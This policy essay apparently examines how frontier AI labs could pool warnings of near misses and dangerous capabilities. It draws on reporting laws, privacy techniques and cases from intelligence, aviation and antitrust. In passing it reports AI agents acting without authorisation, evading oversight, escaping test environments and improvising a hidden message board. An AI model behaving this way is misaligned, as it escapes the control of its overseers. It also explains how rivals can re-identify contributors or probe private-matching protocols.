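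American drug makers have had a similar opportunity for decades. Anyone can petition the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about a drug's safety, and makers of brand-name drugs have often done so when a cheaper generic copy was awaiting approval. In 2007, Congress tried to limit this by making petitioners certify their claims and restricting the FDA's power to delay approvals because of petitions. Carrier and Minniti (2016) found in *Citizen Petitions* that the FDA still denied 92% of the petitions covered by that law between 2011 and 2015. Some of the denied petitions were probably sincere, but a brand-name company can earn so much from a few extra months without competition that a weak petition may be worth filing.

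Labs can check some alarms themselves. If one lab reports a bypass, the others can try it that afternoon. They can't easily check what a rival says about its own unreleased model, so exaggeration is a bigger danger with capability results. One remedy is to expect a lab that asks others to delay a release to delay its own too. A leader with a product ready to launch would then lose a lot by lying, though a lab with nothing to release would lose much less.

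### How sharing bodies buy contributions

The Cyber Threat Alliance, through which security companies share threat information, requires its members to contribute. Fortinet, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and Symantec founded it in 2014, and at first each contributing member had to supply at least 1,000 new samples of malicious software a day. The Alliance now scores submissions automatically and requires members to meet a minimum. A submission earns more points if it includes context, such as the stage of an attack at which the sender saw an indicator. CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing had no such requirement, and its users complained of too little context.

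Members also share research with one another before publishing it. In May 2018 Cisco's researchers gave the Alliance advance notice of VPNFilter, malicious software that had infected at least 500,000 routers and storage devices, so that other members could prepare their defences. Such cases are encouraging, but nobody appears to have measured how many more attacks members stop because they belong to the Alliance.

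A quota works for security companies because they see new malicious software every day. A lab might have two escapes in a year, or none, so a quota would encourage it to pad its reports with trivial incidents. It would make more sense to require every lab to run an agreed search of its test records each quarter and file the result, even if it found nothing. The others would then notice if a lab stopped filing, though they would still have to trust that it had searched properly.

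VirusTotal, a Google service that runs suspicious files through many companies' virus scanners, offers some evidence that access rules get rivals to contribute. Some newer security companies were using the results without contributing scanners. In May 2016 VirusTotal announced that companies would have to add a scanner to its public service to keep receiving the other scanners' results through its data feed. CrowdStrike added its scanner that August, and other newer companies followed. The threat was credible because VirusTotal could easily tell who had contributed and the companies wanted the data.

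Voluntary pools can also attract people without such pressure, at least in an emergency. *Helping Hands* (Bouwman and colleagues, 2022) tracked the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, which had more than 4,000 members. Most of the coalition's blocklist came from existing industry sources. But detection systems had already flagged only 25% of the pandemic-related web domains when it listed them, compared with 58% of the whole list. The volunteers seem to have added most where the threat was new, as many AI threats will be.

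Protection from penalties can encourage companies to report, as it does pilots. In 1993 the US Justice Department made immunity automatic for the first company to confess to a cartel before an investigation began. Applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month. A regulator could waive penalties for the first lab to report a fault that several labs share, such as a contractor's leaky test environment. This would do less to encourage reports of a near miss that only one lab knows about, because that lab has no reason to fear that someone else will report it first.

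### What the law already requires

Advocates of compulsory reporting argue that labs will volunteer only information that does them little harm. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour, including models that acted without authorisation or evaded oversight (Associated Press, *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly*, 2026). Two months later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging at least 80 undisclosed loss-of-control incidents (Mills, *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegation, and the two figures may use different definitions. But if Bonta is even roughly right, the public had heard about only a small share of the incidents OpenAI knew about.

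California passed its reporting law, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York followed with the RAISE Act. The full texts, in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, use nearly the same definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and a voluntary code of practice gives the details. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act's reporting duty still applies to it.

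| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a developer must report | Harm from a catastrophic risk; unauthorised access to weights, or loss of control, that causes death or injury; some deception by a model | The same | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
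| To whom | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who else may see the report | The legislature, the governor, federal and state agencies | Other government bodies, possibly including the attorney general | Officials with a duty of confidentiality |
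| What the authority publishes | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from January 2028 | No regular incident summary |
| Status in early December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

In both states, a developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. New York's can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The New York office may also write rules that require more reporting, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out, so the duty there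 could grow without a new law.

### Near misses and capability findings

Most near misses fall outside the state definitions. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if someone dies or is hurt. Observers described the Hugging Face breach as the first real-world case of the loss of control that researchers had long feared (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*), but it injured nobody. SB 53 did not cover it, and Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, has called that a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

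The definition's part about deception comes closest to covering a near miss, because it requires no injury. It applies only when a model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents improvised a message board in May, but a lawyer could argue that the board deceived nobody, or that it didn't raise the risk of a catastrophe.

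In Europe, a near miss alone doesn't require a report either. Under the code, a company that reports a serious incident should include any near misses that seem connected to it. This would help investigators, but only after the harm had occurred. The July breach might qualify as a serious incident, if the rules cover internal models.

Capability findings are not incidents under any of these laws, but regulators can learn about some of them in other ways. In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must send confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. OpenAI's alarming August result on Astra could have belonged in such a summary. But OpenAI settled the question in less than four weeks, so a quarterly summary might have arrived too late to help. Under the European code, companies give the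 AI Office a safety report on a model when they release it, which is even later for a model they have been using internally.

The same developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes a complaint by The Midas Project, a watchdog group, which argued in September that OpenAI had failed to publish assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. So a legal duty can leave gaps too, though outsiders noticed this one because the missing document was supposed to be public.

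The number of incidents labs have reported is unknown. California takes reports from developers and the public through a confidential website. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the website but doesn't give a count of reports, and the European Commission doesn't appear to have published a count either. The thresholds are so high that the number could be zero.

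None of these laws requires the authority to warn other labs. A rival that reads California's first summary in 2027 may learn that someone had an incident, but the state must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity. The laws mainly help governments find out what labs know. To pool warning signs, an official would still have to compare the reports and tell the other labs what they meant.

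### Federal bills that would replace the state laws

The most detailed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would cover more near misses. Its definition includes loss of control and unauthorised access to weights, without requiring death or injury, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that three of the four triggers require no harm and that the deadline is 72 hours. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July breach under this definition. The bill would also stop states from imposing their own frontier reporting and audit duties, and it targets SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law.

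Reports would go to a new under secretary at the Commerce Department, and state attorneys general could choose to receive them. The Secretary of Commerce would gain the power to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's experience in June suggests how a lab might feel about sending early evidence to that department. Under the bill, though, officials would have to justify a suspension at a hearing if the lab requested one. A final order would expire after 90 days unless officials made a new finding.

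Other lawmakers have gone further on capability findings. A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A Senate draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). These bills have moved slowly. LegiScan (2026) lists the *FRONTIER Act* as pending in committee. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by September 17.

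Both states have also prepared for a federal system by letting their agencies accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard instead of state rules. New York would still require a copy of each report.

### Whether duties discourage volunteers

Not all developers oppose compulsory reporting. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, wants reporting duties to stay narrow. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report different things. It also warns that a short deadline can force a company to explain an incident before it has finished investigating. The state laws partly address these concerns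 by requiring only a short, plain description and letting developers amend it later.

The Forum's concern that sharing could trigger a duty to report is harder to dismiss. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline starts running once a developer has learned enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. A rival's warning could complete the evidence for that belief, so a cautious lawyer might prefer not to receive it. The same lawyer might advise against a search of old test records like the one Anthropic did in July, because it could uncover something the lab would have to report.

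Prosecutors have given labs further reasons to be cautious. Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California then sued, blaming the breach on a lack of safeguards, according to CalMatters' *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Yet OpenAI published its six reports in September, after Alabama had subpoenaed it. Legal pressure evidently didn't stop it from publishing them, although nobody outside the company knows what it left out.

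Aviation offers better evidence, because compulsory and voluntary reporting have operated side by side there for decades. American aircraft operators must immediately notify the NTSB of accidents and a short list of serious incidents, such as a fire in flight, all of which are hard to hide. Pilots still voluntarily report their own mistakes to NASA, which the authorities might otherwise never discover.

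Danish air traffic controllers had been reluctant to report mistakes because they feared punishment and bad publicity. In 2001 Denmark passed a law that made reporting compulsory, kept the reports confidential, and protected controllers from punishment for what they reported. Controllers could still be punished for failing to report. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, says that the Danish air traffic service received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. Reports of aircraft coming too close together rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. Most of the increase probably came from controllers reporting incidents they would previously have kept to themselves, since they are unlikely to have suddenly become so much worse at their jobs.

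Denmark introduced the duty and the protection together, so its figures can't show which mattered more. Evidence from American hospitals suggests that a duty alone may achieve little. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, requires hospitals to track harm to patients, but in 2012 the health department's inspector general found that staff had not reported 86% of harmful events to their hospitals' own incident systems, partly because they misunderstood what counted as harm. An engineer who has to decide whether a message board "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" could easily make the same mistake.

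SB 53 and the RAISE Act require labs to report without giving them the Danish protection. Both laws keep reports from the public, but neither bars the state from using a report against the lab that sent it. New York's office must consider forwarding reports to the attorney general, who enforces the Act. A law closer to Denmark's would punish a lab for failing to search its records or for hiding what it found, and would bar prosecutors from using the report itself. Legislators would find that hard to defend after the summer of 2026, because they would be promising leniency to companies whose models had broken into other people's computers.

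## Whether a contributor stays hidden among so few

A lab would need fewer legal promises if nobody could tell which lab had sent a report. Pilots already have this protection because the United States has hundreds of thousands of them. Once NASA removes the name from a report about a confusing sign, a great many of them could have written it. The Frontier Model Forum has six members, all publicly known, so removing the name from one of their reports leaves only six possible authors.

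### What a total gives away

Suppose six labs use secret sharing to count how many of them have a model that can escape from a standard test environment. Each lab enters 1 for yes or 0 for no, and the protocol outputs only the total. Even if the cryptography works perfectly, the total can reveal a lot about individual labs' answers.

If the total is 1, the lab that answered yes learns that no other lab did, and each of the others learns that the yes came from one of five labs. They won't suspect all five equally. Suppose they had given the leading lab a 50% chance of having such a model and the other four a 10% chance each. In odds, that is 1 for the leader and 1/9 for each of the rest, so a total of 1 raises the probability that the leader has one to 1/(1 + 4/9), or about 69%. A total of 0 or 6 reveals every lab's answer. With any total, five labs that share their answers can subtract them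 from it to learn the sixth's.

Falzon and Tang, in *Learning from Functionality Outputs*, note that cryptographers' definitions of security typically leave out what the answer itself reveals. *Two and Three-Party Digital Goods Auctions* (2020) argues that participants should be able to measure this risk before they join. The labs in this example can calculate it. If each lab independently has a 20% chance of answering yes, the total will be 0 in 26% of cases and 1 in 39%. So about two times in three, the result will either reveal every answer or show the only lab that answered yes that it is ahead of all its rivals.

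Comparing two totals can reveal even more. Suppose the count is 2 in February, a seventh lab joins in March, and the count rises to 3. Unless one of the original six changed its answer, everyone knows the newcomer answered yes. A rule against publishing small numbers would not prevent this. If the original six labs report 40 escapes over a year and all seven report 47, the newcomer had 7.

### Six firms and their losses

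Researchers have found this weakness in SCRAM, a working platform built at MIT that adds up companies' losses from cyberattacks while the data stays encrypted. It also began with six firms, which took part in 2020, according to *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues. *Advancing SCRAM*, a 2024 thesis by Magrefty, showed that the published totals could reveal sensitive information about individual firms. Magrefty used linear programming, which can find the largest and smallest values a hidden number could have, given everything published.

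Pooled statistics can reveal one firm's loss through simple arithmetic. Suppose a pool announces that two incidents cost $30 million in total, and that one of them cost between $5,000 and $50,000. The other must have cost between $29.95 million and $29.995 million, and the firm that had the small incident can work out the exact figure by subtracting its own loss. Each additional statistic narrows the possibilities, and a later SCRAM study of 25 firms produced 161 statistics.

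SCRAM's developers expected a larger group to reduce the chance of revealing the size of a single incident. But many of the firms they wanted to recruit asked to see the first results before contributing, according to Help Net Security's *Which cybersecurity failures cost companies the most*. The firms that contribute first therefore do so when the group is smallest and this protection is weakest.

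### Meat companies that identified their rivals

The American meat industry is a well-documented case of competitors identifying one another in anonymous reports. Agri Stats, a data company, collects detailed figures from rival chicken, pork and turkey processors and sells them reports that omit company names. The US government sued it in 2023, alleging that the exchange helped processors raise prices. The complaint, in the Federal Register's *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (2026), describes processors routinely working out whose figures were whose. Staff from several departments at Tyson held regular meetings for what the company called the "naming process". An employee at Mountaire considered identifying companies part of her job. A Butterball employee boasted, "I can pick the companies for rankings with 100% certainty". Agri Stats agreed to a proposed settlement in May 2026 without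 admitting the allegations.

The processors could identify plants by simple methods. Each report began with a list of the plants in it, so a reader only had to match names to figures, and an insider might recognise a plant by an unusual product. Agri Stats often gave figures to four decimal places, so once a Tyson director had identified a plant in one report, he could search for the same number in the others and find the rest of that plant's data. In a separate case, poultry workers alleged that processors had matched anonymous wage data to rivals' plants in much the same way, according to the law firm WSGR.

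A near-miss report can contain equally distinctive details. Suppose that in June a neutral body had circulated an anonymous account of agents using an improvised message board. Once the story of OpenAI's agents became public, readers would have known the account's source. If the account also mentioned an unusual testing tool, they could have searched other anonymous reports for that tool to find ones that might have come from OpenAI.

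The proposed settlement would ban rankings, lists of participants and counts of contributors. In reports covering at least half of US sales in a segment, totals and averages would have to combine data from at least three processors, with none supplying more than 70% of it. The data would have to be at least 45 days old on average. These rules would protect labs less. Banning a list of participants achieves little when everyone already knows who they are. In the earlier example, three labs had 4, 0 and 7 escapes. Their total of 11 would pass, because the largest share is 64%, but the lab with 7 could still work out that the other two had 4 between them.

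American antitrust agencies once presumed that an information exchange was lawful if an outside body ran it, at least five firms contributed, none supplied more than 25% of any figure and the data was more than three months old. They withdrew that guidance in 2023, and WSGR writes that it is now unclear whether any such safe zone remains. Labs would often have failed the old test anyway. If they had five escapes in a quarter, a lab with two of them would account for 40% of the total, which is above the 25% limit.

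The European Commission's *UK Agricultural Tractor Registration Exchange* (1992) examined an exchange of sales data among eight tractor manufacturers and importers. It accepted industry totals in principle but objected to any based on fewer than ten tractors, because they could reveal one competitor's exact sales. By that standard, the labs could rarely publish a count of escapes. The AEA, the trade association that ran the exchange, now waits a year before publishing sales by brand because of competition law, according to its *United Kingdom Monthly Tractor Registrations*.

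### Hiding one answer with noise

Differential privacy adds random noise to the published figure to limit what anyone can learn about a single contributor. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) is the standard textbook. A method has privacy parameter ε (epsilon) if changing one contributor's answer alters the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718. A smaller ε means stronger privacy.

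For a count of yes answers, the usual method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks at zero. A value becomes less likely by a factor of e^ε with each step of 1 away from zero. With ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. Suppose the labs publish a count of 1.7. If the true count is 2, the noise was −0.3. If it is 3, the noise was −1.3, which is 2.718 times less likely. No published count can be stronger evidence for 2 over 3 than that. Someone who knows the true count is either 2 or 3, and thinks both equally likely, will guess correctly only about 70% of the time.

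| ε | Standard deviation of the noise | Highest level a 50% suspicion of one lab can reach | Chance of correctly telling 2 from 3 | Chance of correctly telling 0 from 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 52% | 52% | 63% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 73% | 70% | 98% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 95% | 89% | Over 99% |

The limits in the third column hold even if the other five labs share their answers with each other. But a single lab's answer can change the count from 2 to 3, so noise that hides the answer also hides that change. With ε = 0.1, readers can barely tell whether no labs or all six have the capability. This problem hardly arises with pilots, because if 3,000 of 10,000 had misread a sign, noise of 1.4 would make no practical difference to the count.

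Repeated counts weaken the protection because their values of ε add up. If the labs publish four quarterly counts with ε = 1 and nobody's answer changes, a 50% suspicion could rise to 98% by the end of the year.

The noise must also be hidden from everyone, since anyone who knew it could subtract it. The labs could generate it jointly without any of them learning it, or each could randomise its own answer before sending it, a method called randomised response. For ε = 1, a lab would send its true answer 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise. The lab can then deny that its recorded answer was true, but the estimate of the total becomes less accurate, with a standard deviation of about 2.4 for six labs.

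Magrefty found existing privacy techniques inadequate for datasets as small as SCRAM's. He proposed turning numbers into yes-or-no questions for randomised response, or grouping similar values and publishing a summary of each group. Both could help with records of losses, where a rough picture is useful, but would help less with a count of six, where members may need to know whether one more lab has seen the danger.

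### Publishing less, later or with more contributors

The labs could also agree to publish a total only if it is at least 3, which would stop a total of 1 from pointing to a single lab. But if each lab has a 20% chance of answering yes, the total would stay secret 90% of the time. The rule would also suppress the earliest warnings, when only one or two labs have seen a new danger.

It might work better for the labs to ask only whether at least two of them have seen the capability. A lab with an alarming result would learn whether anyone else had one too. If the answer were no, the labs that had seen nothing could not tell whether one lab had seen the capability or none had. However, a yes would not show whether two labs had seen it or all six, and a lab that was alone would still find out that it was ahead. Five labs could also still work out the sixth's answer by pooling their own, if exactly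 one of the five had answered yes.

Delaying a disclosure makes it less useful to competitors but also less useful as a warning. Information released after 45 days would have come too late to help OpenAI interpret its August tests of Astra. A year's delay would be acceptable for studying trends in test failures, but not for repairing a leaking test environment.

Cloud companies, evaluators and insurers could join to make the group larger. With 30 contributors and a total of 1, each contributor that answered no would have 29 suspects. That is true only if all 30 could plausibly have answered yes. If everyone knows that only six of them have models strong enough to escape, the other 24 don't help hide the one that answered yes. They would help more with a question to which many could plausibly answer yes, such as whether a particular criminal group had tried to open accounts.

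Extra contributors also make double counting more likely. An evaluator and its client might both report the same escape, or an insurer might report an incident that its customer had already entered. Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have two roles, since they run cloud services and also belong to the Forum. Each would have to decide whether to answer once or twice.

### What the cryptography cannot check

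Secure computation works with whatever the parties enter. The documentation for Google's *Private Join and Compute*, a tool that matches two parties' lists and adds up values attached to the matches, warns that the tool does not check whether an input is real. The documentation recommends considering whether anyone has a reason to lie.

A lab might have a reason to lie. Suppose three labs have seen a dangerous capability, but one of them enters 0 instead of 1. The published total is 2. The dishonest lab adds 1 and knows that the total should be 3, while its rivals believe the wrong figure. Abbe and colleagues argued that privacy removes most of the reason to lie, but here privacy lets a lab mislead its rivals without losing any information itself.

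Honest labs can also enter figures that don't measure the same thing. Suppose two labs have identical models that escape in 10% of attempts, but one lab gives its model a single attempt and the other allows ten. The chance of at least one escape is 10% at the first lab and 65% at the second, so the two labs could easily give different answers about equally dangerous models.

*Orchestrating Collaborative Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that one firm in SCRAM's early trial submitted wrongly formatted data, which harmed the analysis. As in Estonia, nobody can look through the individual records for errors. Reynolds and colleagues describe an automatic check that the system runs before a firm uploads its file, but such a check can't detect when two firms understood a question differently. The team accepts some imprecision in exchange for privacy.

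A party can also enter guesses. In the matching procedure described earlier, Lab B could add 1,000 people it had never banned to its list and learn which of them Lab A had banned. Telling Lab B only the number of matches would slow it down but not stop it. Suppose Lab B has 1,024 guesses and a first run finds one match. It can submit half of them, see whether the match is still there, and keep halving the remaining names. Ten more runs will identify the person.

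*AnonPSI* (2023) describes more efficient attacks that need only a few runs. In a test on COVID-19 contact tracing, Guo, Han and colleagues (*Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, 2022) identified about 26 infected patients' tokens, which the system used in place of names, in 135 runs. Some protocols are even easier to exploit. Raguso et al. (2026) point out that if two labs compute the combined contents of their lists, one can enter an empty list and receive everything on the other's.

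### Who would check the inputs

An outside auditor could inspect each lab's records and digitally sign the entries, and the protocol could reject anything without a signature. The outside auditors required by the White House accord could do this. It would prevent invented names and make false counts much harder to enter. But the auditor would see the information that the cryptography was meant to hide, and if several labs hired the same auditor, they would again be relying on a trusted central party.

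According to the complaint in the Federal Register, Agri Stats took data directly from processors' accounting systems and checked it, so processors could not easily hide or alter their figures. But its staff could see everyone's data, and in 2016 an account manager told Cargill how its turkey prices compared with those of other suppliers at Walmart and two other grocery chains. The government also considers a data exchange riskier for competition when rivals trust its accuracy. Auditing would make a safety pool more useful if members shared counts of test failures, but it would help them run a cartel if they shared launch plans.

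In a lighter check, each lab would deposit an encrypted copy of its records before the computation, in a form it could not change later. An auditor could then open a random sample. Sampling would reveal less to the auditor but would also miss some lies.

To make results comparable, the labs could agree to use the same test, number of attempts and definition of an escape. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could write and update these rules, but smaller developers would have to trust a body whose founders compete with them.

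Limiting how often labs can run matches would make it harder to test guesses. If Lab B could run only one match a month, its search through 1,024 names would take eleven months. But the limit would also give a banned user weeks to open accounts elsewhere before an honest lab could check. Someone would have to enforce the limit and stop labs from borrowing their partners' unused runs. Raguso et al. examine whether parties can get around safeguards such as minimum thresholds and required authorisation, so labs should not assume a limit works just because a protocol has one.

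### How much protection each proposal gives

| Proposal | Who directly knows the contributor | What rivals can infer | Who can check what it submitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government centre | Analysts with access to the source file | The lab, if the warning contains distinctive details | Analysts, who can question the lab and compare intelligence |
| Companies' own body | Its staff, and any rival that receives the report directly | The lab, if few members could have written the report | Other labs, if they can repeat the test |
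| Neutral body | Its staff, until they remove the name | The lab, if the account contains distinctive details | Staff, who can call the reporter before removing the name |
| Secret sharing | Everyone knows who took part, but nobody sees an individual answer unless the share-holders collude | Some answers from the total, and the last one if all the others compare notes | Nobody, without an outside audit |
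| Private matching | The other lab | Which of its guesses are on the list | Nobody, without an outside audit |
| Threshold escrow | The lawyer, after a match | The other lab's identity, if the lawyer brings them together | The lawyer, after a match |

A neutral body is a reasonable compromise for near misses, because its staff can correct mistakes before they delete the contributor's name. For a yes-or-no question about an unreleased model, secret sharing hides more from the people running the system, but a small total can still let rivals identify the lab. A government centre could keep rivals from seeing that total, though the lab would have to tell the government its answer.

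Anonymity may hide a contributor better from the public than from competitors. CalMatters (2025) notes that because California's yearly summary is anonymous, the public can learn less about which models are dangerous. But people at other labs may recognise an incident from its date or the kind of test involved.

None of these designs hides the records on a lab's own computers. An attorney general who reads that one of six labs had a serious incident could subpoena all six.

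## Whether pooled warnings are acted on

Twenty days before the attacks of September 11, 2001, two FBI analysts had pooled enough government records to know that a man with links to al-Qaeda had entered the United States. The FBI assigned the search to an agent who had never handled a terrorism lead and gave him 30 days to complete it. The pooling was late but successful, and the attacks still happened.

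### Two hijackers and a routine search

*The System Was Blinking Red*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report, traces what officials knew about Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, who helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA followed Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Kuala Lumpur, then lost him and his companions in Bangkok.

| Date | What officials learned | Why it went no further |
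|---|---|---|
| January 2000 | The CIA knew that Mihdhar had a US visa | It did not tell the FBI or put him on the State Department's watchlist |
| March 2000 | A cable told the CIA that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles in January | Several people opened it, but the officer following the trail had moved to other work |
| January 2001 | An informant recognised a planner of the attack on the warship USS Cole in a photograph from Kuala Lumpur | The CIA recorded this in internal reports that the FBI's investigators could not read |
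| August 2001 | Two FBI analysts learned that Mihdhar had entered the country again in July | The FBI marked the search "Routine" |

The best chance to combine these facts earlier came on June 11, 2001, when analysts from the CIA and the FBI met the New York agents who were investigating the Cole attack. The FBI analyst showed them photographs from Kuala Lumpur. She had also found intercepts linking Mihdhar to a suspected terrorist facility that the agents would have recognised from an earlier case. But she could not share the intercepts with criminal investigators unless a Justice Department office agreed, a restriction much like originator control. The CIA analyst knew about the visa and Hazmi's flight, but nobody asked him what he knew, and he later said he had no authority to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed he would have spoken up if he had anything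 to add. Two days later Mihdhar received a new visa, and on July 4 he landed in New York.

The facts were connected in August because a CIA official, on a hunch, asked an FBI analyst on loan to the CIA to reread the old cables in her free time. Both men were on the watchlist by August 24. Four days later, FBI headquarters asked New York to find Mihdhar. An experienced Cole investigator wanted to join the search, but an analyst told him that "the wall", a set of rules separating intelligence from criminal cases, forbade it. She was mistaken, because the NSA had already cleared its information for him and he could have looked for Mihdhar as part of the Cole case. He wrote back that "someday someone will die". The agent assigned the search checked some local databases and a hotel, and wrote to the Los Angeles office on September 11.

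The two men were using their real names, so the Commission thinks that more people and a different approach might have let the FBI find them, though it would also have needed luck. In the Commission's view, the FBI could then have held both men over immigration violations or as witnesses in the Cole case, and their detention alone might have derailed the plot. Some FBI witnesses had said that agents could only have followed the men onto the planes.

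The 9/11 Commission thought the underlying problem was that nobody was firmly in charge of the case. It considered the usual description, a failure to share information, too narrow because that described the symptoms. The FBI was also poorly equipped to recognise what it had. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Handling of Intelligence Information* (2005) found that the FBI lacked an effective programme for analysing intelligence. The fusion centres that states and cities built afterwards addressed sharing more than the question of who was in charge.

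### 15,214 close approaches near Washington

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The helicopter was following Route 4, a published path along the river's east bank. The jet was landing on runway 33, whose approach crosses the same stretch of river. The NTSB calculates in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that a helicopter above the bank at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would pass about 75 feet below a plane on the normal descent. The helicopter was above that limit when the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

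Between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 cases they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Most of these encounters were probably not near misses. The counts come from radar, which does not show whether a pilot could see the other aircraft and had agreed to keep clear of it, a normal procedure called visual separation. But the 85 closest encounters averaged about two a month, and several other sets of records held signs of the same danger.

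| Record | What it held about airplanes and helicopters near the airport | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| FAA flight tracks, 2018 to early 2025 | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes | The FAA's air traffic organisation |
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines, 2020–2024 | 85 close calls among 16,116 reports (the match with the radar figure is a coincidence) | Airlines and ASIAS |
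| Controllers' compulsory reports, 2013–2024 | 90 close calls among 172,518 reports | The FAA's air traffic organisation and ASIAS |
| NASA's confidential reports, 1988–2024 | 33 close calls | Anyone |
| Army near-miss reports, 2019 to early 2025 | None | The Army |

Nobody was monitoring the radar counts before the crash. An automated FAA tool flagged 874 risky encounters in the area between June 2022 and May 2025, but the staff who reviewed them looked mainly for broken rules and classed none as a near midair collision. ASIAS, the programme through which airlines pool flight data, had detected clusters of cockpit collision warnings at two bridges. It could not detect a similar cluster beside the runway because aircraft suppress the strongest of those warnings at low altitude.

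The helicopter operators were the easiest to warn, but most did not know they had been setting off alarms in airliners. One operator changed its procedures as soon as it found out. The Army took no part in ASIAS and did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety.

Better data might not have been enough, because the controllers in the airport's tower already understood the danger. After a near miss in the same area in 2013, they formed a working group, which proposed moving Route 4 east, over a highway. Members recall no formal reply, though one remembers hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or "continuity of government operations". The NTSB found no record of the requests or any replies.

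In 2022 the group made a more modest request, asking the FAA to mark three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where the aircraft later collided. The chart office refused because hotspots are a category for ground movements and the chart's specification did not include them. It accepted other changes from the group that were meant to reduce noise. The FAA's own rules also required an annual review of the routes, but the agency could not produce evidence of one.

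In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB first blames the FAA for where it put the route and for failing to review routes and data or act on recommendations. It also blames heavy reliance on visual separation, the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear, an overworked tower, and the Army's failure to teach its pilots how far off their altimeters could be. It lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor. Pooling might still have mattered, since a count of 15,214 would have been harder to dismiss than a working group's concerns. But changing the route was evidently feasible, because the FAA removed that part of it about six weeks after the crash.

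### Noise, disbelief and specific warnings

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic account of how a government can hold the right information and still be surprised. American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages in 1941. Some messages pointed to Hawaii, but many others pointed to Southeast Asia, the Philippines or the Soviet Union, and the true signals were lost among the false ones. The 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight* quotes her remark that, after the event, "a signal is always crystal clear". If she is right, pooling can make things worse, because analysts who combine their sources also combine the noise and would need better ways to filter it.

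In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), the political scientist Richard Betts argues that the worst mistakes usually come from the leaders who receive intelligence, and only occasionally from the people who collect or analyse it. Warnings are nearly always ambiguous, so leaders fit them to what they already expect. He doubts that reorganising agencies can cure this, since each remedy tends to bring a new problem. For example, a more sensitive warning system produces more false alarms, which teach people to ignore it. Israel called up reservists in May 1973 because it feared an Egyptian attack that did not come. When similar signs appeared that autumn, its leaders hesitated until the morning of the day Egypt and Syria attacked.

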